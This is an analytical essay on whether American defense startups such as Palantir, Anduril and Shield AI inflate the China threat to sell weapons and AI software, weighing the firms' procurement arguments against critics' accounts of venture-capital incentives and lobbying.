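# The China threat as a sales argument for defense startups

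## What threat inflation means and who the defense startups are

Over the past two decades, a group of American technology companies known as defense startups has grown up to sell software, drones and missiles to the US military. A defense startup is a young company that sells mainly or largely to the military and relies at first on venture capital, which is money invested in many young firms in the hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses on the rest. The term is also used for firms that began this way but are no longer small, such as Palantir and Anduril. The companies' founders and investors argue that China's military build-up and its progress in artificial intelligence leave the United States little time, so the Pentagon (the US defense department, since 2025 also called the Department of War) must buy such products faster and under looser rules. Critics accuse the firms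 of threat inflation, meaning that they exaggerate a danger from which they profit. Other analysts accept that China is a serious military threat but doubt that these products, on these terms, are the answer to it.

### Defining threat inflation

Threat inflation is speech that makes a danger seem greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. The term came into wide use after the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration had justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons it turned out not to have. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009), a collection of essays on that war and the war on terror, gives the standard definition, which is an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Thrall and Cramer add that many scholars, including some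 of their contributors, find the wording imperfect. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants a smaller US military role abroad, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation as "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger" and adds that it need not involve lying.

Friedman gives the example of a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire whose friend warns about avalanches and tells true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The friend leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope, so the skier ends up more afraid than the facts warrant. Claims about armies can work in the same way. Glaser and Preble, also writing for the Cato Institute, quote a newspaper headline in which China "has power to crush U.S. in Pacific within hours". Readers learn from it what China might be able to do, but not how likely Beijing is to try.

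Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves "threat inflation" for people who knowingly exaggerate. Someone who honestly believes the danger is massive, and appeals to fear to get something done about it, engages in "threat emphasis". The distinction matters morally but is hard to apply, as Rosenberg concedes, because it depends on what the speaker intends. An investor who has come to believe the worst about China inflates the threat by Friedman's definition but only emphasizes it by Rosenberg's. Friedman's definition is easier to test because evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can show that a claim is exaggerated, while very little can show what an investor privately believes.

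Thrall and Cramer sort explanations of threat inflation into four families. Realists hold that governments prudently plan for the worst because they cannot know what other states intend. Psychological explanations are based on errors of reasoning, such as attributing a rival's arms purchases to hostility and one's own to necessity. Domestic-political explanations focus on the votes, budgets, careers and profits that people can gain by exaggerating a danger. Constructivists argue that a nation's identity and history shape which foreigners it fears.

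The realist account doubles as an objection to the whole idea. If nobody can know a rival's intentions, then "inflated" may be no more than a label, stuck on afterwards, for a worst case that did not come about. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a partial way out with four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
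- worst-case assertions on one factual matter after another, when the matters have little to do with each other;
- a stricter standard of proof for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence;
- circular reasoning, as when US officials took Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of hidden weapons and the supposed weapons as evidence of hostility.

Expert opinion on the facts can be wrong, so the realist's complaint still applies to the plausibility test. But a careful reader can spot double standards and circular arguments before anyone knows how events will turn out. This makes the list useful for judging warnings about a war with China, which has not happened.

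### Who gains, who pays and who can check

Friedman's own explanation belongs to the domestic-political family and is the natural place to start if one suspects a sales pitch. It begins with how a policy distributes its costs. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army hired Anduril to extend a new command network to more units. The $1.8 billion is a ceiling on what the Army may spend, and the amount it has obligated, or committed to pay, can be far lower. Even if the Army spends all of it, the cost is roughly $5 per American, or about a dollar a year, and hardly anyone will write to Congress over that. Anduril, however, stands to gain enough from the contract to put a great deal of effort into winning and defending it.

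Most voters do not find out whether a defense purchase makes sense, because doing so takes time and one voter's opinion will not change the decision. Economists call this rational ignorance. It is worse in defense because few organizations can afford the satellites needed to locate foreign missiles, and governments keep much of what they learn secret. Most of what the public hears about foreign forces therefore comes from government officials or from analysts with ties to the government. People with a stake in the policy have every reason to gather evidence, hire experts and present the results. Everyone else relies on shortcuts such as party, ideology or respect for the military.

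In most areas of policy, rival interests push back, but the arms business seldom faces such opposition. Friedman quotes Les Aspin, a congressman who later became defense secretary, on the reason: "On the other side, there is no other side." Friedman concludes, as a rough rule, that a threat gets an expensive, aggressive response when the benefits of responding go to a few groups and the costs are spread widely. The response is feeble when a few groups bear the costs and the benefits are spread widely. When both are concentrated, the two camps fight and the debate is more balanced. Interest groups that form around a threat also tend to outlast it. Glaser and Preble cite Colin Powell, the top US military officer when the Cold War ended, who recalled of the Soviet Union that "we lost our best enemy".

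Unlike the older contractors Friedman describes, the founders of the new firms write books, manifestos and blog posts about the fate of the West under their own names. Friedman thinks arms makers do little to promote threats themselves because they are "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras". They pay for studies, lobby, and above all spread jobs across congressional districts, and they leave the detailed warnings to generals, politicians and friendly experts. Perhaps audiences discount the bias less than Friedman expected. The founders may also be addressing engineers and investors as much as voters. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, complains in a recent book that the country's best engineers were building delivery apps when they could have worked on its military strength.

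Friedman allows that competition can give rivals a reason to dispute each other's accounts of the enemy, as when an air force fears losing money to the army. The startups have powerful rivals in the prime contractors, the large established arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and RTX that hold most big weapons contracts. But the two groups compete over who should build the drones, and neither would gain by showing that the country needs fewer of them.

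### Why open debate may not correct the error

In a democracy, exaggerated claims are supposed to lose out under public scrutiny. Political scientists call this the marketplace of ideas, and Kaufmann's article is the best-known study of a case in which it failed. Kaufmann gives five reasons for the failure before the Iraq war. The White House changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region to whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans at home. It also controlled the intelligence, releasing part of an official estimate in October 2002 and withholding forty caveats and dissents until the following July. It had the authority any president has in foreign affairs. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not check the White House. Finally, the attacks of September 11, 2001 had left the public unwilling to doubt the threat. Kaufmann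 considers all of these except the last to be built into American politics.

Other scholars dispute the diagnosis. Krebs and Kaufmann debated it in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Cramer attributes the outcome to a norm of patriotism, not to presidential power or fear after September 11. This norm made opposing the war look politically ruinous, so Democrats with doubts kept quiet.

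A company selling drones is in a much weaker position than a president selling a war, because it has no intelligence agency and cannot classify dissenting views. But it can still replace the question "Is this drone worth the price?" with "Do you want to lose to China?", which is easier for a salesman. It can also benefit from the fear of looking soft. Rosenberg finds that American politicians have so far faced few negative consequences for being tough on China, although 78 percent of respondents in a 2023 poll wanted their leaders to focus more on avoiding a war with China than on preparing for one.

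### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about the startups often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a claim exaggerates what China has built or intends to do, and the evidence is intelligence estimates and studies of the PLA. The second is whether the speaker gains from the claim, which contracts, shareholdings and lobbying records can show. The third is whether the proposed remedy follows from the claim, which depends on how well the product works and what else the money could buy.

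Whether a warning is exaggerated is a separate question from whether the person giving it sells weapons. Around 1960, politicians with no weapons to sell warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. Glaser and Preble, who are skeptical of alarm, grant that Europe underestimated Hitler, with grave consequences. A British aircraft maker who had warned of this in 1935 would have been both self-interested and correct.

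People can also use a real threat to justify a policy that has little to do with it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the Eisenhower administration and its allies in Congress used the shock to pass a large education bill, which they named the National Defense Education Act. Sputnik was real, but that didn't show that school funding was the right response. Rosenberg gives a more recent example. Representative Ted Yoho had run for Congress to end foreign aid, but in 2018 he backed a new agency to finance development abroad and said his change of mind was "all about China". If the threat can change a vote that much, a policy justified by it should be judged on its own merits.

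### The firms and their investors

Palantir is the oldest of the main firms. Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* recounts that Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and others founded it in 2003, during the war on terror, and that it sells software that soldiers, spies and police use to analyze large amounts of data. Palmer Luckey, the inventor of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, started Anduril in 2017. Its core product is Lattice, software that links sensors, vehicles and weapons and now underpins the Army's new command network. Anduril also builds uncrewed combat aircraft and, under an agreement that Singsit (2026) describes in *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW*, cheap long-range missiles. The company, now a startup only by origin, is also going into shipbuilding. *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026) reports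 that it will put $3.7 billion into a Maryland shipyard.

Shield AI, founded in 2015, makes Hivemind, software that flies military aircraft without a pilot. Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* describes its use in the Air Force's new drones. The company is also developing its own pilotless fighter jet, the X-BAT. Scale AI fits the term "defense startup" least well, because it became known for labeling the data used to train commercial AI models, though it also sells data services and AI tools to the military. It is included here largely because of its co-founder Alexandr Wang, since hired by Meta, who calls the use of AI for US national security a "moral imperative".

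The venture capital firm Founders Fund, which Thiel co-founded, backed Palantir and Anduril, and one of its partners, Trae Stephens, co-founded Anduril. Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Anduril and Shield AI. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals". Because the funds have such close ties to these companies, it makes little sense to treat what they publish about China as outside commentary.

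### How the Pentagon buys, and why prototypes are not enough

A military service that wants a new weapon normally sets out its requirements and requests the money well in advance. Congress then approves funds year by year, keeping money for research separate from money for buying in quantity. A startup can often win research money for a prototype, but to sell the finished product in quantity it needs a service to sponsor it and a place in the purchasing budget, which can take years. Meanwhile it must pay its engineers, usually with only one large customer in prospect. People in the business call this gap the valley of death. Lockheed Martin can wait because older programs bring in revenue, but a startup has only its investors' money, and those investors are counting on a few very large successes, which prototypes alone won't produce. According to industry group figures cited by Fang, the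 top 100 venture-backed defense companies together receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

The Pentagon can move faster by using other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting rules. It uses them for prototypes and increasingly for production. In October 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced that the Navy had added $150 million to such an agreement for the X-BAT. *Shield AI lands $150M Navy contract to advance AI-piloted fighter jet* (Cook, 2026) reports that the company is matching the sum with $150 million of its own. Matching funds spare the taxpayer some of the risk but leave the company with more to lose if no production order follows.

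The Army's TITAN program is an example of a product moving from prototype to production. TITAN is a vehicle-mounted station that gathers data from satellites, drones and other sensors and uses AI to suggest targets. Palantir beat RTX to a $178.4 million deal for ten prototypes in 2024. In September 2026, after what the project manager counted as four years of prototyping, the Army placed production orders worth $127 million with Palantir and $65 million with Anduril (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The orders cover eight more vehicles over 18 months.

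The Air Force's drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters, are a bigger prize. Anduril won a prototype award in April 2024 and a production contract in June 2026, which the company says is the fastest a fighter has moved between those stages in more than 50 years. The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen* adds that the Air Force did not disclose the price or size of the order, but wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. The Air Force is buying the flight software separately from six suppliers, including Shield AI and Lockheed Martin. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that moving this fast would help the service "stay ahead of the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's phrase for China.

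## The firms' case: China is arming fast and the Pentagon buys too slowly

Leaders of the new firms have set out their case in books and manifestos. Anduril published a mission document, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, in 2022. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published *The Defense Reformation*, eighteen theses in the manner of Martin Luther, in 2024 and a book, *Mobilize*, in 2026. Christian Brose, a former adviser to Senator John McCain who is now Anduril's president, wrote *The Kill Chain*, on the future of high-tech war. Karp's complaint about engineers and delivery apps comes from *The Technological Republic*. He also published a short manifesto in April 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), who covered the manifesto for Fortune, concluded that Palantir was "done being subtle about what it believes".

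Sankar describes the present as a "hot Cold War II" and an "undeclared state of emergency". In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) said that defense innovation and procurement were broken "at precisely the moment we need them to deter and defeat our enemies".

### The argument in five steps

Brose writes mostly about factories and Sankar mostly about bureaucracy, but their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

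1. China is building military capacity on a scale the United States cannot now match.
2. Software and cheap autonomous weapons increasingly decide wars.
3. The primes, under the Pentagon's present rules, cannot supply such weapons in the numbers needed.
4. If the gap opens, deterrence fails and China may go to war.
5. The Pentagon must therefore buy faster, and buy from new firms.

Only the firms' claims about the build-up and deterrence concern China. Their claim about the prime contractors and their conclusion concern American procurement. Their claim about software and autonomy concerns war in general, and much of the evidence for it comes from Ukraine. Someone could therefore accept everything the firms say about China and still doubt that the Pentagon should buy from them, or think the Pentagon buys badly regardless of what China does.

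In *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, Brose (2024) told a House committee that China has an estimated two hundred times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States and also outproduces it in combat aircraft, missiles and drones. The Pentagon asked for just 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles in its 2024 budget. Brose cited war games suggesting that American forces would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of fighting China. Sankar objects to the phrase "near-peer", which he considers a euphemism for "peer".

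Brose argues that cheap drones have changed what a military needs. In *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (Douthat and Brose, 2026), he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that Ukraine could not have stayed in the war for over four years without them. In 2026, Iran kept threatening shipping in the Strait of Hormuz with drones and robotic boats after American strikes had reportedly destroyed much of its navy and air force. Brose wants a "high-low mix", in which cheap weapons back up the ones he calls "exquisite", meaning scarce, sophisticated and slow to build. He would keep aircraft carriers and stealth fighters.

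Sankar blames the Pentagon for the primes' failure to build in bulk. The Pentagon is a monopsony, the only buyer in its market, and it often pays on a cost-plus basis, reimbursing a contractor's costs and adding a profit. Luckey said in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, that this weakens the incentive to cut costs. A contractor that finds a way to make a $6 million item for $3 million also shrinks the sum on which it earns its profit.

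By Sankar's figures, defense specialists received 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell. Most of the rest went to companies with civilian businesses, such as Chrysler, which made both cars and missiles. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, officials told 51 contractors that they would not all survive. Five remain, and specialists now receive 86 percent of the spending.

Anduril draws the clearest link between China and procurement in its mission document. Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) reproduces a passage about Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who gave the Pentagon its budgeting system in the early 1960s. McNamara did not think the Soviet Union could out-innovate the United States, so he designed the system for efficiency and predictability. Anduril argues that such a system becomes dangerous when the rival can innovate.

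Brose's favorite comparison is with Tesla. One Tesla factory makes four to five thousand cars a week at $37,000 each, while the line for the JASSM-ER, a long-range air-launched missile, makes 525 a year at $1.35 million each. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tesla has millions of possible customers and the missile has very few, so part of the difference comes from the size of the orders. But Brose told Douthat that spending on weapons such as Patriot and Tomahawk missiles had roughly tripled in ten years, while output rose by only 14 percent for one and 23 percent for another. If those figures are right, bigger orders alone won't fix the problem, though some of the missiles already paid for may not have arrived yet.

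His solution is to design weapons that ordinary factories can make. Anduril is building a test vehicle for the Air Force, and it shapes the airframe with a process that manufacturers use for fiberglass bathtubs and casts the fuel tank the way other companies cast large toys. It is also building a factory in Ohio, Arsenal-1, that Brose says will produce tens of thousands of autonomous vehicles and weapons a year.

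The case for urgency depends on deterrence, which means persuading a rival that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Sankar told the Senate that "the flow of mass production is the deterrent", not a stockpile. He says Ukraine used up ten years of production in ten weeks, so an enemy will look at what American factories can replace. According to Shortform's *The Companies Changing Warfare Forever* (2026), a summary of a podcast with Sankar and Trae Stephens, Stephens warns that nobody can build the missing factories once a war has begun.

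The founders use these complaints to argue for a long list of reforms. Sankar wants the Pentagon to move money between projects in two months instead of two years, and to reserve cost-plus contracts for rare cases such as aircraft carriers. He would also give the regional commands that fight the wars a share of the buying budget, so that the services have to compete for their business. Anduril wants every competition to end in a meaningful contract and software companies to win prime contracts. Luckey now has an official platform for such ideas. Terrill (2026), in *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*, reports that Luckey is leading Project Meridian, the Pentagon's 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields, with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich.

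### Alexandr Wang and the "AI war"

Wang made a similar case for AI. On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In an accompanying letter, which Scale AI posted online, Wang asked the new administration to redirect federal AI spending, train a workforce, make every agency "AI-ready" by 2027, expand energy production and regulate AI sector by sector. He wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that the Chinese government was spending about ten times as much as the American government on adopting AI.

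The request that matters most to Scale is for the government to divide its AI spending more like leading technology companies do. According to Wang, those companies spend about 60 percent of their AI investment on computing power, 30 percent on data and 10 percent on algorithms, while the government spends roughly 90 percent on algorithms. Scale's business is data, so the change would send federal money into its own market.

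It is also not obvious that the government should copy the companies' way of investing, which Wang credits with making American commercial AI the best in the world. If the companies already pay for computing and data, the government may do more good by funding the research they spend least on.

Wang's account of the data problem has shifted too. In January he told Albergotti that the US government has far more data than the Chinese Communist Party in many areas, including national security. By June he was saying that the two countries were "neck and neck" in AI but that China was ahead on data (Combs, 2025, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data*). Both claims can be true if, as the letter suggests, American agencies hold a lot of data in a form that AI systems can't use, though Scale sells the service of preparing data for AI.

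Albergotti thinks dismissing such proposals as self-interested hype is a "huge mistake", because ignoring AI could have dire consequences for the United States. That is a good reason to take AI seriously, but it does not show that Wang's budget split is right.

### The firms' answer to the charge of self-interest

The firms' best answer is that they risk their own money. Luckey calls Anduril a "defense product company" because it decides what to build, pays to develop it and only then tries to sell it. He told the Hoover Institution that Anduril had put $900 million into developing its pilotless fighter, the Fury, and the factory to build it. Sankar wants everyone to work this way, and notes that Apple did not charge iPhone buyers for its failed self-driving car.

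A company that bears its own losses has good reason not to build weapons nobody needs, but it is still not a neutral judge of the threat. Anduril has put $900 million into an aircraft and needs the Air Force to keep buying it, and the Air Force justifies the purchase by pointing to China. An investor's stake doesn't prove a belief about Chinese intentions either, because an investor can bet purely on what governments will spend. The title of Gordon (2025), *'Better put some chips down or you're going to miss out'*, quotes Steve Simoni, the cofounder of a robotic-weapons company, explaining why venture capitalists were pouring money into defense while conflict was rising.

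Several of the founders also took up defense work when Silicon Valley disapproved of it. Megan Milam, an Anduril executive, told the same conference that the firm had been "the most controversial company in tech" six years earlier, in about 2019. Luckey had sold Oculus to Facebook for $2 billion and could have done something more popular. This is decent evidence that the founders mean what they say, though sincere people can still exaggerate a threat. Palantir made its early commitment during the war on terror, so that commitment shows a belief in defense work but not a long-held view of China.

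Another answer is that the primes have more to gain from a larger budget. They already hold most of the big contracts, so they would collect most of any increase. But a company with a tiny share of the budget can grow a lot without an increase if the Pentagon moves money from old weapons to new ones. Brose seems to have seen this in 2025, when the Pentagon asked its commanders to list about $50 billion in possible cuts. In InnovationAus' *At Avalon, Anduril declares good 'vibes' from Trump Pentagon*, he suggests that the aim might be to "harvest money" for "new and different types of military capabilities", which is what Anduril makes.

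Luckey has gone further and said that the budget itself could fall. CNBC's *Anduril founder says U.S. can spend billions less on defense* quotes him complaining that the country spends "too much money on the wrong thing". According to Deep News' *Anduril Founder Advocates for Efficiency Over Spending in US Defense*, he said in February 2026 that a reformed industry could meet the goals of a $1.5 trillion budget for well under $1 trillion. He added that he would love to see the budget drop below $500 billion, provided the country still got the equipment it needed. That would cut current spending of about $900 billion by nearly half, but Luckey was describing a hope for after the reforms, not proposing an immediate cut.

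Luckey was franker three months later, when he was asked in the Hoover Institution interview whether $1.5 trillion was too much. He said he couldn't say so "because then I'm liable to get less of it". He hoped Congress would approve the money this year and that in ten years the budget would be "a fraction of that". He also recalled that the first page of Anduril's pitch to investors promised to save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year by making tens of billions. Anduril could grow much larger even if the budget shrank, so his hope for a smaller budget is weaker evidence of disinterest than it first appears.

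Luckey similarly supports limits on dividends and share buybacks at defense companies. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the limits might hurt Anduril, which is reportedly preparing to go public. For now they would hurt the prime contractors more, because Anduril, by Luckey's account, reinvests all its money in research and development.

### Gaps in the argument

The argument is weakest where it moves from China to a particular product. Brose begins with Chinese shipyards and ends with Arsenal, which he introduces as "our latest product". In testimony to Congress a year earlier, *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, his colleague Schimpf (2023) similarly went from the need to "reboot" the arsenal of democracy to Anduril's Lattice software within a few sentences. A shortage of ships and missiles is a reason to produce more of them, but the Pentagon could do that by placing longer orders with existing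 contractors or by buying from shipyards in Japan and South Korea.

Brose replies that the United States lacks the money, time and skilled labor to build enough traditional weapons, so it must also build simpler ones. This is a serious argument for simpler weapons, but not for buying them from any particular company. If a bathtub maker can join the supply chain, a prime contractor could presumably learn to design weapons with parts that a bathtub maker can produce. Brose argues that only a software company can do this, but relies mainly on the examples of Tesla, Apple and SpaceX, none of which mass-produces weapons.

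Sankar says the rate of production deters China, but Palantir sells software, which he calls the most important weapon system. *The War Over Defense Tech*, a critical essay (Glickman 2025), remarks that readers of his lament for American industry might have expected a program to support manufacturing. Software may well help factories run faster, but that claim needs its own evidence. Some of the firms' demands have even less to do with China. Anduril wants suppliers of small programs to keep more of the rights to their technical data, but the merits of that policy don't depend on China's military buildup.

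The lesson from Ukraine is also hard to apply to the Pacific. Brose concedes that the small, short-range drones familiar from Ukraine would not be enough there and that the United States needs much larger ones with longer range. Ukraine offers the least evidence about these larger drones, which will also cost more.

The war the firms warn of could also come before some of their new weapons are ready. Sankar warns that Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan before the decade is out. Yet when the Hoover interviewer asked what the Navy should look like in three years, Luckey answered that "you can't do much in three years". He thought useful contributions would take about five years and the really interesting ones about ten. He agreed that in the meantime the United States must refill its stocks of existing weapons such as the Tomahawk, which RTX makes. So if war is close,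 much of the urgent spending should go to the primes. The problem is smaller for drones, since Anduril's pilotless fighter already has a production contract.

Sankar's evidence on deterrence is a list of adversaries' actions since about 2014, including Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's militarization of the Spratly Islands. These actions show that rivals were willing to take risks, but not that they did so because American factories were too slow. Deterrence also depends on whether a rival believes the United States would fight. Luckey himself doubts that Americans would support another large ground war, even for a good cause, and more drones will not remove that doubt. He wants the country to become "the world gun store" and arm its allies to defend themselves, which is consistent with his doubts about public support.

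Luckey also gave the Hoover Institution a reason for the gap with China that is unrelated to procurement. China, he said, is building its military for one job, the conquest of Taiwan, while the United States prepares to fight anywhere, in every climate and against many kinds of enemy. If so, Washington could narrow the gap by giving up some of its other missions. Luckey does say that America should stop being the world's police, but he still hopes for the $1.5 trillion.

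## The critics' case: fear of China is being used to sell weapons and software

The firms' critics read the same manifestos as a sales campaign, but they disagree about how much of the danger is invented. The strong version of the charge is that the threat is manufactured, and that Americans would have little reason to fear China if nobody profited from the fear. The weak version is that China's build-up is real, but the firms make it sound bigger, closer or more certain than it is. Friedman's definition of threat inflation covers both. Proof that China was preparing to take Taiwan by force would refute the strong version, but it would not necessarily refute the weak one, since a company might still be exaggerating the date or the odds.

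The firms' profits alone don't prove either version, since a self-interested warning can still be correct. But a profit motive can explain why a company would choose the most alarming reading of uncertain evidence. The critics' most detailed explanation based on profit concerns venture capital.

### How venture capital rewards urgency

In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) traces the firms' hurry to how venture funds make money. A fund collects money from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals. Its managers charge 2 to 3 percent a year and keep 20 to 30 percent of the gains when they sell their stakes. They usually have ten to twelve years to sell, through a stock market listing or a takeover by a larger company. About 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns.

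Suppose a fund puts $2 million into each of fifty startups and wants to triple its $100 million. If three of the startups have to supply 60 percent of the $300 million, each must return $60 million, or thirty times what the fund paid. Schwarz puts the target for a winner higher, sometimes at 50 or 100 times the investment.

Defense is a bad place to look for that kind of growth. The main customer is one government, whose budget grows slowly and whose contracts used to take 18 to 24 months to finalize. A startup raises money every 12 to 18 months and has to look more valuable each time. Selling the company to a prime contractor rarely helps. Investors quoted by Schwarz estimate that a sale that might bring "10X or 15X" in software normally brings one or two times in defense. So the startup has to grow large enough to go public, which only about 1 percent of startups ever do.

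Until then, the fund depends on the company's valuation, the price investors put on it at each funding round. A valuation can far exceed revenue because it is based on expected sales. When it rises, the fund can report a gain without selling any shares, and its managers can raise a bigger fund and charge fees on that. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024), by William Hartung and Michael Brenes, gives the example of Rebellion Defense, an AI company backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The company began raising venture capital before it had won a contract, and it was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding.

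The prospect of a war with China helps with both problems. It makes large future orders believable to investors and gives the Pentagon a reason not to spend two years on a contract. Investors can profit even if the war never happens. Schwarz borrows this point from Mark Howard, a scholar of venture capital, who observes that investors have often sold before anyone knows whether a predicted crisis will come. For example, someone who sells shares in 2027 can profit from the fear of a war in 2030. In a later essay, *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (2026), Schwarz calls this capital "impatient" and argues that startups that need it have to overpromise.

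The incentive to sell through fear is real, but it applies to genuine emergencies as well as invented ones. Schwarz's own example is the COVID pandemic, a real emergency that shortened Palantir's sales process. Palantir started 83 new customer engagements in the pandemic's first three weeks and moved its stock market listing forward by a year.

The explanation based on a fund's ten-year deadline also fits some firms better than others. Palantir took seventeen years to go public, from 2003 to 2020, and its early investors have been free to sell since then, so a fund's deadline does not explain why Karp still warns about China. The explanation fits Anduril better, because Anduril has not yet gone public. Showing that venture capital makes the difference would require comparing what venture-backed firms say about China with what other military suppliers say. Schwarz does not make this comparison,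 and the primes, which have no venture investors to repay, also gain from fear of China.

Schwarz writes that an internal team at Anduril uses the slogan "China 27", meaning that it will disregard any weapon that would not be ready for a war with China by 2027. Schwarz thinks this shows how deeply the company has absorbed the story of the China threat. But employees have little reason to keep up a sales pitch among themselves, so the slogan is also some evidence that they believe the pitch.

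### A new branch of the arms lobby

Hartung and Brenes focus more on whom the funds hire than on how they work. They argue that the startups and their investors have become a second arms lobby, which has copied the prime contractors' methods and added some of its own. Under American law, a retired officer who joins a venture capital firm does not count as a lobbyist, even if the firm invests heavily in weapons. The limits on lobbying former colleagues therefore don't apply, and the officer does not have to report the contacts. Dozens of former military officials have taken jobs with the startups and the funds that back them.

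Hartung and Brenes also point to Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who left the House in 2024 for a job at Palantir while arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States must win a new cold war with China. They fairly present this as a case where money and ideology coincide. But Gallagher had led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and already held these views when Palantir hired him, so the company could amplify his warning without anyone having to lie.

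Rebellion Defense is a less helpful case for the critics. The company gave military officials tours, hired lobbyists and former Pentagon staff, and had Schmidt's backing. In 2023 it still failed to win the contract on which it had staked its future, and its chief executive resigned, which shows that connections and alarm about China don't guarantee a sale. Hartung and Brenes acknowledge that private investors, not taxpayers, bore the losses. But they call the case a cautionary tale because the government might feel obliged to rescue a startup that held large contracts. That could happen, but Rebellion's failure is no evidence for it.

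Nobody knows how much money is behind the new lobby. Hartung and Brenes found press estimates of venture investment in defense startups that ranged from about $6 billion a year to $33 billion in 2022 alone. They blame a lack of disclosure, though part of the gap may come from different definitions of a defense company. SpaceX, for example, launches satellites for civilian customers as well as for the Pentagon. Hartung and Brenes want Congress to make the funds name their investors and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers independent advice on technology until Congress closed it in 1995.

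They also predicted that the Pentagon would not pay for new weapons by giving up old ones, because the services, the primes and members of Congress would defend existing programs. The budget would have to grow to fund both the primes and the startups. The proposed $1.5 trillion budget is consistent with that prediction, although it doesn't show that the startups caused the increase.

In a 2024 report for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González makes the related argument that hype about AI weapons feeds military budgets. Part of the evidence is that the Pentagon has opened an Office of Strategic Capital to connect startups with private investors, and that Lockheed Martin and RTX have set up their own venture funds. Promises and money evidently circulate among the same people, but that does not show which came first. In 2015, two years before Anduril was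 founded, the Pentagon opened a Silicon Valley office to fund small military startups, so some of the demand came from the Pentagon itself.

Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) make the harshest version of the Quincy critique in a magazine article, *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*. They describe Karp, Thiel and Luckey as "techno-militarists" who want to run the country's defense policy as well as supply its military. They would treat Palantir and Anduril as vendors, pay them for products that pass independent tests and give them no say over budgets or foreign policy. They like the idea of breaking the primes' hold on weapons contracts, and they concede that Luckey's talk of a much smaller budget seems "almost revolutionary" coming from a weapons maker. But they worry that cheap autonomous weapons would make it more tempting to go to war.

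The article also exaggerates. It says Elon Musk gave "tens of billions of dollars" to the 2024 Trump campaign, but his reported spending on that election was under $300 million.

The Quincy Institute favors diplomacy and a smaller military role for the United States. Abou-Elias and Hartung write that security comes from diplomacy, restraint and economic justice, so they would oppose much of the Pentagon's spending whatever Palantir said about China. This does not make them wrong, just as Palantir's contracts do not make Karp wrong, but a reader can learn little about the People's Liberation Army from their opposition. The 2024 brief contains almost no evidence about Chinese forces. Its case rests on who profits and on the disappointing record of earlier "miracle weapons", so someone who thinks China is very dangerous could accept most of it.

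### What speed does to an army

Schwarz is mainly concerned with what happens to the military once it adopts its suppliers' habits. Investors use "10x" for a product or a return ten times better than usual. The US Army now has a "10X Platoon", which experiments with robots and AI, and the British government wants an army that is "10x more lethal". In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers. Schwarz later estimated that investors expect a startup to show progress in about the same time. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who launched the plan, told an Andreessen Horowitz event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or violated the Constitution.

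Schwarz expects the rush to put flawed products into use. Moving fast is more dangerous for an army than for a software company, because a flawed targeting system may kill the wrong people rather than just lose investors' money. The military could also become dependent on its suppliers. Palantir's Sankar and others have argued that the Pentagon should loosen its demands for ownership of the intellectual property it pays for. If it did, a supplier could charge what it liked for updates to software the military relied on.

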